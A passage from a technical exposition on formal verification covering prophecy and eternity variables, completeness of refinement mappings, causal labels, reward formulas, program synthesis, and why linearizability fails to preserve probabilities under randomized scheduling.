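Machine closure means that every finite run of the state machine can be completed. Without this hypothesis, an author could put every requirement into the liveness condition and none into the state machine. Suppose S2 is the hour clock from the first section, and S1 has a state machine that lets the display jump from any hour to any other, plus the condition that the display must behave like an hour clock. S1 and S2 then permit the same traces. But a refinement mapping has to take every step of S1's state machine to a legal step of S2 or a stuttering step,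 and a jump from 3 to 9 is neither. Auxiliary variables don't help, because they keep every step of the original state machine possible.

The second hypothesis is that S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism, which limits its hidden choices. This means that any finite beginning of a visible trace that S2 permits matches only finitely many sequences of complete states, counting sequences that differ only by stuttering as one.

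Abadi and Lamport use the unlimited counter to show how completeness can fail. S1 counts up from 0, has no hidden state, and has the liveness condition that it eventually stops. S2 is the enlarged version of the counter, which chooses the number of remaining counts at the start from all the natural numbers and stores it in hidden state. Both specifications permit exactly the traces that count to some number and stop. A mapping from S1 to S2 would have to supply the number of remaining counts, and a prophecy variable cannot provide it because P6 allows only finitely many predictions for each state. The theorem's other two hypotheses hold here, so the failure is due to S2's lack of finite invisible nondeterminism.

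As we saw with this counter, an infinite hidden choice can make a state machine impose a liveness requirement. Abadi and Lamport think a state machine should impose only safety requirements on the visible variables, and they prove that finite invisible nondeterminism guarantees this. They also prove that for any safety requirement on the visible variables, some state machine with finite invisible nondeterminism generates it. The machine's hidden state stores all the visible states so far.

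S2 is internally continuous if it permits a complete trace whenever it permits the trace's visible part, which may be infinite, and every finite beginning of the trace is also the beginning of a permitted trace.

To see how this can fail, let S1 be a counter that may stop or count forever. S2 is the same counter with a hidden bit that never changes and is true exactly when the counter eventually stops. S2 forbids the trace that counts forever with the bit true. But it allows the visible part of this trace, and it allows every finite prefix of the trace, since the counter could still stop.

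No prophecy variable gives a mapping here. Suppose some mapping works after we add one to S1. For every *n*, the enlarged specification has a run that counts to *n* and stops, and the mapping must set the bit to true in every state of that run. Each state has only finitely many predictions, so König's lemma applies as it did two sections ago. It gives a run that counts forever, and every finite beginning of this run also begins runs that stop. The mapping depends only on the current state, so it sets the bit to true throughout the infinite run as well. The enlarged specification permits this run because S1 has no liveness condition, but S2 forbids the mapped trace. The same argument holds if we add a history variable first.

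This hypothesis is less restrictive than it may seem. A specification without a liveness condition is always internally continuous. We can make any other specification internally continuous by adding to its liveness condition every trace that its state machine can produce and whose visible part the specification already permits. This doesn't change the visible traces, so a mapping to the modified S2 still proves that S1 implements the original.

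Abadi and Lamport also show that the safety part of a proof does not need internal continuity. If S1 is machine closed, S2's state machine has finite invisible nondeterminism, and S1 implements S2, then S1's state machine alone implements S2's state machine alone. The completeness theorem applies to these two state machines, so for specifications in a suitable form, refinement mappings can always prove the safety requirements. Abadi and Lamport did not know whether a similar result holds for arbitrary liveness requirements.

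### The proof

The proof constructs both variables explicitly.

The history variable h stores the run so far, which ends in the current state and is a finite prefix of a permitted trace of S1. Each step appends the new state to h. Condition H4 requires every step that S1 can take to remain possible, so h must still be a prefix of a permitted trace after the new state is appended. Machine closure guarantees that it is.

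The prophecy variable p stores a finite, stutter-free beginning of a trace permitted by S2, and the visible part of this beginning matches that of h. A step of the enlarged specification can append one state to p, or it can leave p unchanged while S1 takes a step.

The refinement mapping takes each state of the enlarged specification to the last state in p.

As an illustration, suppose S1 describes a single order from Ana. Its status is "open" at first, and later becomes "paid" or "cancelled". S2 has the same visible statuses and also a hidden intention, either "pay" or "cancel", which is fixed from the start. If Ana cancels, the enlarged run looks like this:

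| Status | h | p | Mapped state |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | (open, cancel) | (open, cancel) |
| cancelled | open, cancelled | (open, cancel), (cancelled, cancel) | (cancelled, cancel) |

At the start, p could also have been (open, pay). No step to "cancelled" is possible from there, because S2 has no trace that begins with (open, pay) and continues to "cancelled". So choosing p amounts to a prediction even though p contains only the beginning of an S2 trace, because S2 makes some choices early that can be incompatible with what S1 does later.

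Two of the conditions on prophecy variables take some work to check. For P4, suppose S1 takes a step and we are given the value of p after it. We need a suitable value before it, which we get by cutting p back to its longest prefix that still matches the value of h before the step. If this removes several states, the step puts back one of them, and extra steps that change only p put back the rest.

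P6 requires each state to have at least one prediction and only finitely many. The number is finite because S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism. At least one exists because S1 implements S2. Since h is the beginning of a permitted trace of S1, S2 has a trace with the same visible part, and the matching beginning of that trace is a prediction.

The last step is to show that the mapping is a refinement mapping. The visible variables agree because p matches h. Each mapped step is legal because p is a piece of a legal run of S2. The liveness condition concerns the whole mapped trace. S2 permits the visible part of this trace because S1 implements S2. Each finite beginning of the mapped trace equals some value of p, apart from stuttering, so it is the beginning of a trace that S2 permits. Internal continuity then implies that S2 permits the whole trace.

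### Why a stronger theorem is less useful

We can drop both hypotheses on S2 if we change the definition of a prophecy variable. Abadi and Lamport replace P6 with the requirement that adding the variable leave the visible traces unchanged. The variable can then hold an entire infinite trace τ of S2, together with a position *n*. The enlarged specification chooses τ at the start and never changes it. The first *n* states of τ must always match h, and the mapping returns the *n*th state.

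This works for both of the counters above. But to use such a variable, we have to show that adding it to S1 removes no visible traces, which means that every trace of S1 must have a matching τ. That is the claim that S1 implements S2, which we set out to prove. Abadi and Lamport call the generalization "of little practical value" and do not write out a formal proof. P6 is restrictive, but we can check it one state at a time.

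### Forward and backward simulations

In *Forward and Backward Simulations*, Lynch and Vaandrager (1995) prove a version of the theorem that doesn't use variables. They model systems as automata whose steps are labeled with actions. Some actions are internal, and a trace is the sequence of external actions. The automata have no liveness condition, so machine closure and internal continuity do not arise.

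To compare an automaton A with an automaton B, we link their states by a relation. Unlike a refinement mapping, a relation can link one state of A to several states of B. It is a *forward simulation* if:

1. Every initial state of A has a link to at least one initial state of B.
2. Whenever A can step from s to s′, and s has a link to u, B can get from u to some u′ linked to s′ with the same external actions. B may take several steps or none.

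It is a *backward simulation* if:

1. Every state of A has a link to at least one state of B.
2. Every state of B linked to an initial state of A is itself initial.
3. Whenever A can step from s to s′, and s′ has a link to u′, B can get to u′ from some u linked to s, with the same external actions.

In Ana's order, A decides between paying and cancelling at the end, and B decides at the start. Linking A's "open" state to both (open, pay) and (open, cancel) gives a backward simulation, because both linked states are initial and each outcome can be reached from one of them. The relation is not a forward simulation, because B cannot cancel from (open, pay). No other relation is a forward simulation either, because each initial state of B allows only one of the two outcomes.

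If a forward simulation from A to B exists, every trace of A is also a trace of B, and we can construct the matching run of B from the start. A backward simulation guarantees only that every finite trace of A is a trace of B, unless it relates each state of A to only finitely many states of B. This finiteness condition is the counterpart of P6.

Forward and backward simulations together are enough for every pair of systems, though neither kind is enough alone. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that if every finite trace of A is a trace of B, there is an automaton C with a forward simulation from A to C and a backward simulation from C to B. The states of C are the finite traces of A, and each step appends one action. The forward simulation links each state of A to the traces that can lead to it, and the backward simulation links each trace to the states B can reach by it. The result extends to infinite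 traces if B has finite invisible nondeterminism, because the backward simulation then links each trace to only finitely many states. Finite traces don't require this hypothesis.

Sometimes one simulation is enough. If B is deterministic, meaning that it has one initial state and the external actions so far determine its present state, a forward simulation exists. So a proof needs prophecy only when the abstract system makes hidden choices. If each state of A can be reached by only one run, a backward simulation exists. A history variable that stores the whole run ensures this, which is why Abadi and Lamport's proof adds one before adding the prophecy variable.

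Lynch and Vaandrager also show that a forward simulation from A to B exists exactly when we can add a history variable to A and then find a refinement mapping to B. The same holds for backward simulations and prophecy variables. We can add the two kinds of variable in either order for finite traces, but the order matters for infinite traces. Lynch and Vaandrager give two automata that we can connect with finitely many links per state using a forward simulation followed by a backward one, but the reverse order requires infinitely many.

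### One prediction for the whole run

The restriction to finitely many predictions is a problem for some realistic specifications. *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* (Hesselink, 2018) gives the example of a database in which the proof has to guess the sequence number of a transaction. The specification should let the database run indefinitely, so it can't limit these numbers.

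Hesselink's alternative is an *eternity variable*, which receives an arbitrary value before the run starts and then never changes. A relation specifies which values are compatible with each state, and we discard any run in which the value and the state ever conflict. The variable is auxiliary if every permitted trace of the original specification has at least one value that is compatible with all of its states. This condition is sufficient even when there are infinitely many possible values, and the proof does not use König's lemma.

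An eternity variable solves the problem with the unlimited counter that eventually stops. Let *m* be any natural number, and let R require that the count never exceed *m*. Every run that stops has a suitable *m*, such as its final count. The number of remaining counts in S2 is then *m* minus the present count.

An eternity variable can also make many predictions, because its single value can be an infinite list. Hesselink considers a counter *j* that can increase by 1 or jump back to 0, and must jump back infinitely often. In the abstract specification, a hidden variable predicts how high *j* will get before its next jump. The eternity variable *m* is the list of all these heights. If *j* takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 0, …, then *m* begins with 3, 1. A history variable records the heights so far, and R requires that *m* agree with this record.

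This example also illustrates Hesselink's practical advice. Showing that a suitable *m* exists would normally require reasoning about whole infinite runs. Here, though, the record only gets longer and its entries never change, so a list that agrees with it forever obviously exists. The rest of the proof concerns single states and steps. Hesselink does not claim that every proof can take this form, and the completeness proof uses a different kind of relation R.

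Hesselink proves that history variables, eternity variables and refinement mappings are together complete without machine closure or finite invisible nondeterminism. Internal continuity gives way to a weaker hypothesis, *preservation of quiescence*. Each trace of S1 must have a matching trace of S2 such that, wherever S1 could stop and still satisfy its requirements, S2 could stop too. (In the version that the paper proves, S1 must also take at least as many steps as S2.)

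An informal version of one of Hesselink's examples shows why some such hypothesis is needed. In S1, a light starts on, can go off and on again, and must eventually stay off. Whenever it is off, it can stay off forever. The abstract specification, S2, has two hidden kinds of "off". In "off for good" the light can never go on again, and "off for now" cannot last forever. Suppose the eternity variable predicts that the light will go on again. The enlarged specification still allows the light to stay off forever, because its liveness condition ignores the new variable. The mapped light would then be "off for now" forever, which S2 forbids.

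Hesselink presented a preliminary version of this work at a conference in 2002, and its completeness theorem was wrong. The need for preservation of quiescence became clear only a few weeks before the conference, when the proceedings were already in print.

### Prophecy constants

Lamport and Merz express the same idea in ordinary logic. A *prophecy constant* is a parameter whose value stays the same throughout a run. To prove that S1 implies S2, we show that every trace of S1 satisfies a formula T(*n*) for at least one value of *n*. We then show that T(*n*) implies S2 for an arbitrary *n*. Each value of *n* can have its own refinement mapping.

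This handles both of Abadi and Lamport's counterexamples. For the unlimited counter, T(*n*) is S1 with the added requirement that the count never exceed *n*. For the counter with a hidden bit, the constant predicts whether the run will stop, and the mapping sets the bit to this prediction.

With prophecy constants, a completeness theorem holds for any S1 that consists of a state machine and a supplementary condition, if the language is expressive enough. Lamport and Merz adapt the proof from Hesselink. A history variable *h* counts the steps, and the constant σ is a whole run of S1. The enlarged specification requires that the present state always be the *h*th state of σ. Since S1 implements S2, we can choose for each σ a run of S2 with the same visible part. The mapping takes the present state to the corresponding state of that run. A stuttering variable lines up the two runs if S2 takes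 more steps, and another that changes forever handles runs that halt, so the proof does not need to assume preservation of quiescence.

Lamport and Merz do not recommend this as a method, saying that it puts a "state-based veneer" on a proof about whole runs. Refinement mappings were meant to avoid reasoning about infinite runs. A model checker would also have to handle states that each contain one. The snapshot algorithm in the section on prophecy variables needs a new prediction for every read. A constant would have to encode all the predictions in advance, whereas a prophecy variable can make each one when it is needed.

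### Prophecy for requirements on several traces

The last section ended with requirements of the form "for every trace π there is a trace π′ such that …". One way to check such a requirement is to treat it as a game. The opponent builds π by moving through the system one step at a time, and after each move the prover extends π′. If the prover has a winning strategy, the system meets the requirement. But the prover cannot see the opponent's later moves, so it may lose even when the system meets the requirement.

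In a small example from Beutner and Finkbeiner, the system has one label *a* and can produce every sequence of true and false. The requirement is that, at every step, *a* has the value on π′ that it will have on π one step later. The system meets this requirement, because π without its first step is always a possible trace. But in the game, the prover has to choose the first value on π′ before the opponent chooses the second value on π, and the opponent can then choose the opposite.

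A prophecy fixes this because the prover learns, at each step, whether *a* will be true at the next step of π. The prover copies the answer and wins. In general, a prophecy is a set of traces, and at each step the prover receives one bit that shows whether the rest of π belongs to the set. The opponent supplies the bits but gains nothing by lying, because the prover wins if any bit is wrong.

Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that this method is complete for finite-state systems and HyperLTL formulas of the form "for all traces there exist traces". For each such system and formula, there is a finite set of prophecies with which the prover wins exactly when the system satisfies the formula. Each prophecy is ω-regular, so a finite automaton can represent it.

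The proof constructs the prophecies. Suppose first that the part of the formula after the trace quantifiers is a safety property. A finite automaton can then track whether π and π′ have violated it. For each automaton state *q* and each system state *s*, one prophecy indicates whether some continuation of π′ from *s* would succeed against the rest of π if the automaton is in *q*. The prover always moves to a state from which such a continuation exists. The number of prophecies is at most the number of system states times the number of automaton states. Some dependence on the size of the system is unavoidable. Beutner and Finkbeiner describe a family of systems with about *n* states for which the number of prophecies must grow at least as fast as log *n*.

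These prophecies are not enough for other formulas. Suppose π′ has to predict the next value of *a* on π infinitely often, but not at every step. After any number of wrong guesses, the prover can still succeed later, so every move counts as safe and the prophecies don't help the prover choose. The general construction therefore also identifies the moves that lead to the next success soonest. It compares the possible moves rather than predicting the exact number of steps, which would need infinitely many prophecies.

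LTL formulas cannot always express the prophecies the prover needs, even when the requirement itself is in HyperLTL. In one example, the first step of π′ must show whether a label *b* is ever true at an even step of π. LTL cannot express this, just as it cannot express Wolper's even-step requirement, so no finite set of LTL prophecies lets the prover win. If the requirement begins with several given traces, the prophecies may also have to describe them jointly. For example, the prover may need to know whether two of them will always be equal, which separate predictions about each trace cannot determine.

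Abadi and Lamport's construction can turn a finite system into an infinite one, because its variables store runs of unlimited length. Beutner and Finkbeiner's construction keeps a finite system finite, and a computer can carry it out before anyone knows whether the requirement holds. Their prototype, HyPro, constructs the prophecies automatically when the part of the requirement after the quantifiers is a safety property, but it works only on small systems.

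### What completeness does not provide

The theorems about refinement mappings do not help anyone find the variables. Abadi and Lamport's proof relies on the assumption that S1 implements S2 to show that every state has at least one prediction, so someone still trying to prove that S1 implements S2 cannot use that prophecy variable. In practice, people look for a variable that stores much less than a whole run, and the theorem does not show what it should store. Beutner and Finkbeiner's result is an exception, because its proof is also an algorithm.

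The theorems also do not guarantee that we can write the variables down. Abadi and Lamport work with sets of states and sets of traces, not with formulas, and they say they do not know which languages can describe the variables and mappings. Lamport and Merz assume a sufficiently expressive language, such as TLA+. The LTL example shows that a language can express a requirement but not the prophecies needed to prove it.

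Finally, the enlarged specification may be impossible to run forwards. In Hesselink's example with the jumping counter, the state machine with the eternity variable lets *j* jump back only from the predicted height, but it does not stop *j* from going higher. If the prediction is 3 and *j* reaches 4, *j* can never jump back, and the run violates the liveness condition. Like the impossible prediction *stop* in the section on prophecy variables, this is harmless in a proof but not in a system to be built. Hesselink fixes this by forbidding *j* to exceed the prediction. A machine could then follow the rules step by step, but it would need the list of future heights before the first step.

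## Why a label about the future is not causal

A proof can give each run the predictions that match it, because it deals with complete runs. A device that attaches predictions while the system is running can use only the part of the run that has already happened, which is enough for some labels but not others.

### Causal labels

A label is *causal* if its value at step t depends only on the trace up to and including step t. The term comes from automata theory. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (Drucker and Rabinovich, 2025) applies it to functions that turn one infinite sequence into another. If a machine reads a symbol, updates its state and outputs a symbol at each step, it can compute only causal functions. *The Church Synthesis Problem over Continuous Time* (Rabinovich and Fattal, 2024) also defines *strongly causal* functions, whose output at t depends only on the inputs before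 t.

A label is "causal" here if it depends only on what has happened so far, regardless of cause and effect. The label "this customer has cancelled before" is causal even if old cancellations don't affect later events. The label "this order will be cancelled" is not causal because it depends on a future event, even if the agent causes the cancellation by accepting an order that the shop can't deliver on time.

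A label is not causal if two possible traces agree up to some step t but require different values of the label at t. If no such pair exists for any t, the label is causal, and we can find its value at t by continuing the trace so far in any possible way, since every continuation gives the same value.

Here are two possible traces of the order desk:

| Step | One trace | Another trace |
|---|---|---|
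| 1 | Ana orders a lamp; the agent accepts | Ana orders a lamp; the agent accepts |
| 2 | Ben orders a chair; the agent accepts | Ben orders a chair; the agent accepts |
| 3 | Ana cancels the lamp | Ana pays for the lamp |

The two traces agree up to step 2, but the label "this order will be cancelled" is true at step 1 on one and false at step 1 on the other, so the label is not causal. The label "this customer has cancelled before" is causal, because two traces that agree up to step t have the same order at t and the same cancellations before it, which give the label the same value on both. It is not strongly causal, because its value at step t depends on who orders at t.

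We could fill in the columns about the future earlier, from the bottom up, only because the trace was already complete.

Whether a label is causal depends on which traces are possible. If the shop doesn't allow cancellations, the label "this order will be cancelled" is always false, and therefore causal.

### The argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A signal that a device issues at step t can depend only on the trace up to t.
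2. The correct value of a prophecy variable at t can differ between two traces that agree up to t.
3. So no rule that a device applies during the run gives the correct value on every trace.

The conclusion follows because any rule gives the same value on both traces, and this value is wrong on at least one of them.

The first premise is about information, not computing power. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, define a computer as a function that decides state changes based on a finite beginning of the run. They allow functions that no program could compute, and the argument applies to those too. Random choices don't help either. If a rule answers "true" with probability *q* after the shared beginning, it is wrong with probability *q* on one trace and 1 − *q* on the other, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them.

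The second premise holds for the predictions that proofs need, because if the past always determined the correct value, a history variable could store it. When several values are correct, though, the two-trace test can miss the problem. For example, Hesselink's solution for the unlimited counter starts by choosing a number *m* that the count will never exceed. For any two runs that stop, the larger final count is a correct *m* for both. But no *m* is correct for every run, so no rule can always choose a correct one at the start.

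Predictions can still be right most of the time. If customers cancel one order in ten, always predicting "false" is right for 90% of orders. But if customers decide independently, the probability that this prediction is right for 50 orders in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

### A reward for what happens next

The same problem arises in the language that Thiébaux and colleagues designed for specifying rewards. It is a version of LTL with an extra constant, written here as *pay*, that is true when the agent receives the reward. Its "until" is weak, so "*f* until *g*" can be true even if *g* never becomes true. For example, "always (if *p*, *pay*)" rewards every occurrence of *p*, and "(not *p*) until (*p* and *pay*)" rewards only the first.

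A *reward scheme* determines, after each finite beginning of a trace, whether the agent receives the reward. Many schemes can satisfy the same formula, because "always (if *p*, *pay*)" allows extra rewards when *p* is false. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore take a formula to prescribe only the *required* rewards, which are those given by every scheme that satisfies the formula on all traces.

Their *progression* algorithm works out the rewards as the run unfolds. It carries a formula that describes what the rest of the run must satisfy, and it updates this formula at each step:

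1. Assume that the agent gets no reward now. Replace *pay* by "false" and every fact about the present step by its truth value. Remove one "next" from each part that begins with it. Treat "*f* until *g*" as "*g* or (*f* and next (*f* until *g*))".
2. If the result is not "false", give no reward and carry the result to the next step.
3. If the result is "false", give the reward, repeat the calculation with *pay* replaced by "true", and carry that result instead.

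This works well for the formula that rewards the first *p*. While *p* is false, the formula stays the same and the agent gets nothing. When *p* becomes true, the formula would become "false" without a reward, so the algorithm gives the reward. The formula then becomes "true" and has no further effect.

The formula "if next *p*, *pay*" requires a reward at step 1 if *p* is true at step 2. It is equivalent to "(next not *p*) or *pay*". Suppose *p* is true at step 2.

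| Step | Formula at the start of the step | Result without a reward | Reward | Formula carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (next not *p*) or *pay* | not *p* | no | not *p* |
| 2 | not *p* | false | yes | false |

The reward at step 2 doesn't help, because the formula no longer mentions *pay*. The algorithm has reached a contradiction that no continuation can resolve. The reward was required at step 1, but at that point the run could still have continued with *p* false, and then giving no reward would have been correct.

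Thiébaux and colleagues call such a formula *reward-unstable*, because whether the agent must get a reward at some point depends on what happens afterwards. A formula is *reward-indeterminate* if it does not determine which of several behaviours to reward. Their example is "always (if *p*, *pay*) or always (if not *p*, *pay*)". Formulas with neither defect are *reward-normal*. Formally, this means that, on every trace, a reward scheme satisfies the formula exactly when it gives all the required rewards on that trace.

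The formula "if next *p*, *pay*" fails this condition. Every first step has a continuation in which *p* comes next, so a scheme that satisfies the formula on all traces must give a reward at step 1 of every trace. But on a trace where *p* is false at step 2, a scheme that gives no rewards also satisfies the formula.

Thiébaux and colleagues prove that progression gives exactly the required rewards if the formula is reward-normal and progression never reaches "false". They need the second condition because of odd formulas like "if next next true, *pay*". This formula is reward-normal because there is always a step after the next one, which makes it equivalent to "*pay*". But the algorithm does not detect that "next next false" is a contradiction until it is too late to give the reward.

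In principle, the algorithm could go back and change its earlier decisions, but Thiébaux and colleagues chose not to allow this, for efficiency. Instead, it stops and shows the designer the sequence of states that caused the problem. A planner that only simulates runs could go back, but an agent that learns from real experience has already received its reward for step 1.

A reward formula can use "next" without being unstable. *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney, 2002) gives the example of a reward that arrives *k* steps after a command if *q* is true at that step. By then, the command is in the past and *q* is in the present, so progression can give the reward correctly. Instability arises when a reward comes before the event it depends on.

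### What a trace can meet and what an agent can enforce

The same problem arises in the automatic construction of programs. Church's problem, which Thomas dates to 1957, is to find a procedure that transforms any input sequence, letter by letter, into an output sequence so that the two together meet a given specification. The procedure must produce each output letter before it receives the later input letters, so it must be a causal function.

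According to Pnueli's *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (2006), early work on temporal logic overlooked this restriction. Around 1981, Wolper and Emerson both concluded that a program can implement a specification exactly when some trace satisfies it. Pnueli points out that the resulting programs are acceptable only if the environment cooperates fully. In 1988, Roni Rosner argued that a program should meet its specification in every environment, including hostile ones. A specification that some program can enforce in this way came to be called *realizable*. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) credits Pnueli and Rosner; Abadi, Lamport and Wolper; and David Dill with arguing that the problem should be treated as a game between the program and its environment.

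Kupferman, Sadigh and Seshia distinguish three levels in *Synthesis with Clairvoyance*. Suppose the system controls *p*, the environment controls *q*, and the system moves first at each step.

| Level | Meaning | "*q* is always true" | "*p* always equals *q*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Some trace meets the requirement | yes | yes |
| Universally satisfiable | For every input sequence, some output sequence meets it | no | yes |
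| Realizable | A strategy that uses only past inputs meets it for every input sequence | no | no |

The system can't enforce "*p* always equals *q*", because it chooses *p* first and the environment can then give *q* the other value. If the system could see the whole input sequence in advance, it could enforce the requirement by copying *q* into *p*.

Suppose the order desk's agent must attach a flag to each order that is true exactly when the customer will cancel. Every complete record of what customers did has a correct set of flags, but the agent cannot guarantee correct flags because a customer can always do the opposite of what the flag predicts. More generally, suppose the output must always equal a label that is a function of the inputs. If the system moves first at each step, this requirement is realizable exactly when the label is strongly causal. If the system sees each input before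 choosing that step's output, as the order desk's agent does, the requirement is realizable exactly when the label is causal.

A requirement that mentions a non-causal label can still be realizable. For example, the agent can guarantee that it "never accepts an order that will be cancelled" by declining every order. If it must also accept some orders, it cannot guarantee this, because the customers decide whether to cancel. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper warn against specifications like this, which cover behaviour the implementor does not control.

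Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem for ω-regular requirements in 1969. As Rabinovich and Fattal state the theorem, either a causal function meets the requirement on every input sequence, or the environment has a strongly causal function that defeats every output sequence, but not both. So if the agent can't enforce such a requirement, a hostile environment can defeat the agent without any foresight. An algorithm can decide which side wins and construct a finite-state machine that wins for that side.

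This guarantee depends on time passing in separate steps. Rabinovich and Fattal give an example in continuous time in which the output must change after time 0 but before the input does. Suppose a causal function met this requirement. If the input is constant except for a pulse at time 1, the output must first change at some moment *t* before 1. Now we move the pulse to *t*. The two inputs agree before *t*, so the outputs do too, and the new output doesn't change before *t*, which violates the requirement. A similar argument shows that the environment has no winning strategy either.

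### If the environment is deterministic

One objection to the second premise is that the environment may be deterministic. If the agent's policy is also deterministic and we have complete models of both, we can simulate the rest of the run. Only one continuation is possible, so every label about the future is causal.

However, this doesn't work if the environment reacts to the prediction. For example, a customer might cancel exactly when the flag predicts payment. This customer is deterministic, and we may have a complete model of them, but neither value of the flag is correct.

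Abadi, Lamport and Wolper call a specification *weakly realizable* if, for every deterministic environment, at least one run that the environment allows meets the specification. They prove that weak realizability is equivalent to realizability for *Borel* specifications, a very broad class that contains nearly everything one can naturally write in a temporal logic. The equivalence holds even though weak realizability lets the implementor use complete knowledge of the environment, because the deterministic environments include those that react in the most harmful way.

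Predictions can be correct if the device has a complete model and neither the environment nor the agent reacts to them. The second condition is a problem for learning agents, because a reward is meant to change the agent's policy.

### If the agent controls the later event

The agent may also be able to make a prediction come true. Suppose the label is "the agent will ship this order within three steps". It fails the test for causal labels, since two traces can agree until the agent accepts the order and then differ in whether it ships on time. But an agent that can always ship on time can label the order "true" and then ship it within three steps. The label is then a commitment, and the requirement that it be correct is realizable.

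This avoids the second premise, because an agent that follows such a policy cannot produce a trace in which it breaks its commitment. The first premise still holds, since the signal at acceptance depends only on the past. But the agent needs full control over the event. If the warehouse can run out of lamps, the commitment can fail. The agent cannot make "This order will be cancelled" true or false at will, except by declining the order, because cancellation depends on the customer. Letting the agent guess such a label is a different proposal, which needs a penalty for wrong guesses.

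### If the label looks only a few steps ahead

Some labels depend on only a limited part of the future. If customers must pay or cancel within 30 steps, the trace up to step t + 30 determines whether the order at step t will be cancelled. A device can therefore issue the correct label 30 steps late. Lamport and Merz's specification with the postponed choice also waits, but until the read ends rather than for a fixed number of steps.

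Kupferman and colleagues study systems with a *look-ahead* of *k* steps, which see the inputs up to *k* steps ahead before choosing each output. Look-ahead is realistic when the environment buffers its actions, because the system can then read ahead in the buffer. They note that some specifications are realizable only with look-ahead. With unlimited look-ahead, the realizable specifications are exactly the universally satisfiable ones.

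A fixed horizon makes the delayed label causal, but the label at step t is still non-causal. An agent that needs the label's value when it accepts an order is not helped by learning it 30 steps later. Many labels also have no fixed horizon. Without a deadline, "eventually Ana cancels" becomes certain when she cancels, but if she never does, no finite number of steps can show that it is false.

### Tracking a whole trace without foresight

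The remaining objection is that checking a whole trace never requires predictions. The Büchi automaton described earlier for "eventually *p* is true forever" has to guess when *p* becomes permanently true. But a theorem usually credited to Robert McNaughton shows that every ω-regular property also has a deterministic automaton, if we allow a more flexible acceptance condition.

One suitable kind is the *deterministic parity automaton*. It has exactly one possible move for each state and input, and each state has a number called its priority. The automaton accepts a trace if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For "eventually *p* is true forever", two states are enough:

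- The automaton is in a state with priority 1 whenever the latest *p* was false.
- It is in a state with priority 2 whenever the latest *p* was true.

If *p* is false infinitely often, the smallest recurring priority is 1 and the automaton rejects the trace. Otherwise it is 2 and the automaton accepts.

The state of a deterministic automaton at each step depends only on the trace so far, so it is a causal label that a history variable can store. Designers can restate many requirements that seem to need a prediction so that such an automaton can track them. For example, "the agent never accepts an order that will be cancelled" becomes "no customer ever cancels an accepted order". If the agent accepts Ana's order and she cancels it at step 3, the automaton moves to a violation state at that step.

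*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) shows with an example why it helps to avoid guesses. A nondeterministic automaton reads a sequence of the letters *a* and *b*, and must guess each letter before reading it. It accepts every sequence, because every sequence has a correct series of guesses. But if each letter is independent and equally likely to be *a* or *b*, any strategy for guessing during the run gets the first *n* letters right with probability 1/2ⁿ, and all of them with probability 0. A deterministic automaton with one state accepts the same sequences without guessing. Hahn and colleagues note that a deterministic automaton gives the correct probability of meeting a requirement in any MDP.

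Making the automaton deterministic makes it larger. Pnueli explains that constructing a program from an LTL formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. One exponential comes from translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, and the other from making that automaton deterministic. Kupferman and colleagues attribute the second exponential to the lack of look-ahead. Inputs that begin the same way may need different runs of the nondeterministic automaton, so a deterministic one has to track all the possibilities at once.

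McNaughton's theorem does not make step-by-step labels causal. To label every step with the truth of a formula, such as "eventually *p* is true forever", we could start a new copy of the deterministic automaton at each step. The states of every copy would be causal, but the label at step t is whether the copy started at t accepts, which depends on the rest of the trace. At the order desk, an automaton can record at step 3 that accepting Ana's order was a mistake, but it cannot record this at step 1, when the agent accepts the order.

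## Why proofs that need prophecy do not preserve probabilities

A proof that uses prophecy shows that the specification permits every run of the implementation, but not that both systems produce their runs with the same probabilities.

Researchers on concurrent algorithms came across this gap through linearizability, the standard that Herlihy and Wing's queue has to meet. Each operation on a linearizable object appears to take effect at a single instant, so any result that a program gets from the object could also come from an *atomic* object, whose operations actually happen in a single step.

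Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2011), in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation*, showed that linearizability is not enough for programs that toss coins. A *scheduler* decides which process takes the next step, and researchers treat it as an adversary so that their guarantees hold whatever the timing. When an operation takes several steps, the scheduler can interrupt it, and can sometimes use this to give outcomes probabilities that would be impossible with an atomic object.

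### A read that overlaps a coin toss

In one example, a register holds 1. One process writes 2, tosses a fair coin to choose between 0 and 2, and writes the chosen value. Another process reads the register once. How low can a scheduler make the average value that the reader gets?

With an atomic register, the reader gets 1 before both writes, 2 between them, and 0 or 2 with equal probability after them. The average is never below 1, even if the read is scheduled after the coin flip, because if the coin chooses 2, the register holds 2 both before and after the second write.

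We replace the atomic register with a linearizable one made of three bits, numbered 0 to 2. Its value is the number of the lowest set bit. To write *v*, the writer sets bit *v* and then clears the bits below it. The reader scans up until it finds a set bit, then scans back down and switches to any lower set bit it finds.

At the start only bit 1 is set. The scheduler lets the reader go up as far as bit 1 and then pauses it. The writer completes both writes, and then the reader goes back down and checks bit 0.

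| Coin chooses | Bit 0 after both writes | Reader returns | Where the read fits in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | set | 0 | after both writes |
| 2 | clear | 1 | before both writes |

The average is now 1/2. An atomic register permits each of these runs, but no single scheduling strategy can produce both. The scheduler would have to place the read before or after the first write depending on a coin that the writer has not yet tossed. A refinement mapping has the same difficulty, so it needs a prophecy variable that predicts what the reader will return.

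The scheduler in this example fixes the order of steps in advance, so the order does not depend on the coin flip. In another example from Golab and colleagues, the scheduler lowers the expected sum of the values in a snapshot from −1 to −2.

### A stack that leaks a secret

The same freedom can leak information. In an example from Attiya and Enea, three threads share a stack, whose "pop" operation removes and returns the most recently added element.

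- The first thread pushes 0, then pops a value into a public variable, *low1*.
- The second thread pushes 1, then pops a value into a public variable, *low2*.
- The third thread waits until both pushes are complete, pushes 2, and then reads a secret bit, *high*.

The requirement is that no scheduler can guarantee that *low1* equals *high* or that *low2* equals *high*. Either may equal *high* by chance in a single run, so this is a hyperproperty.

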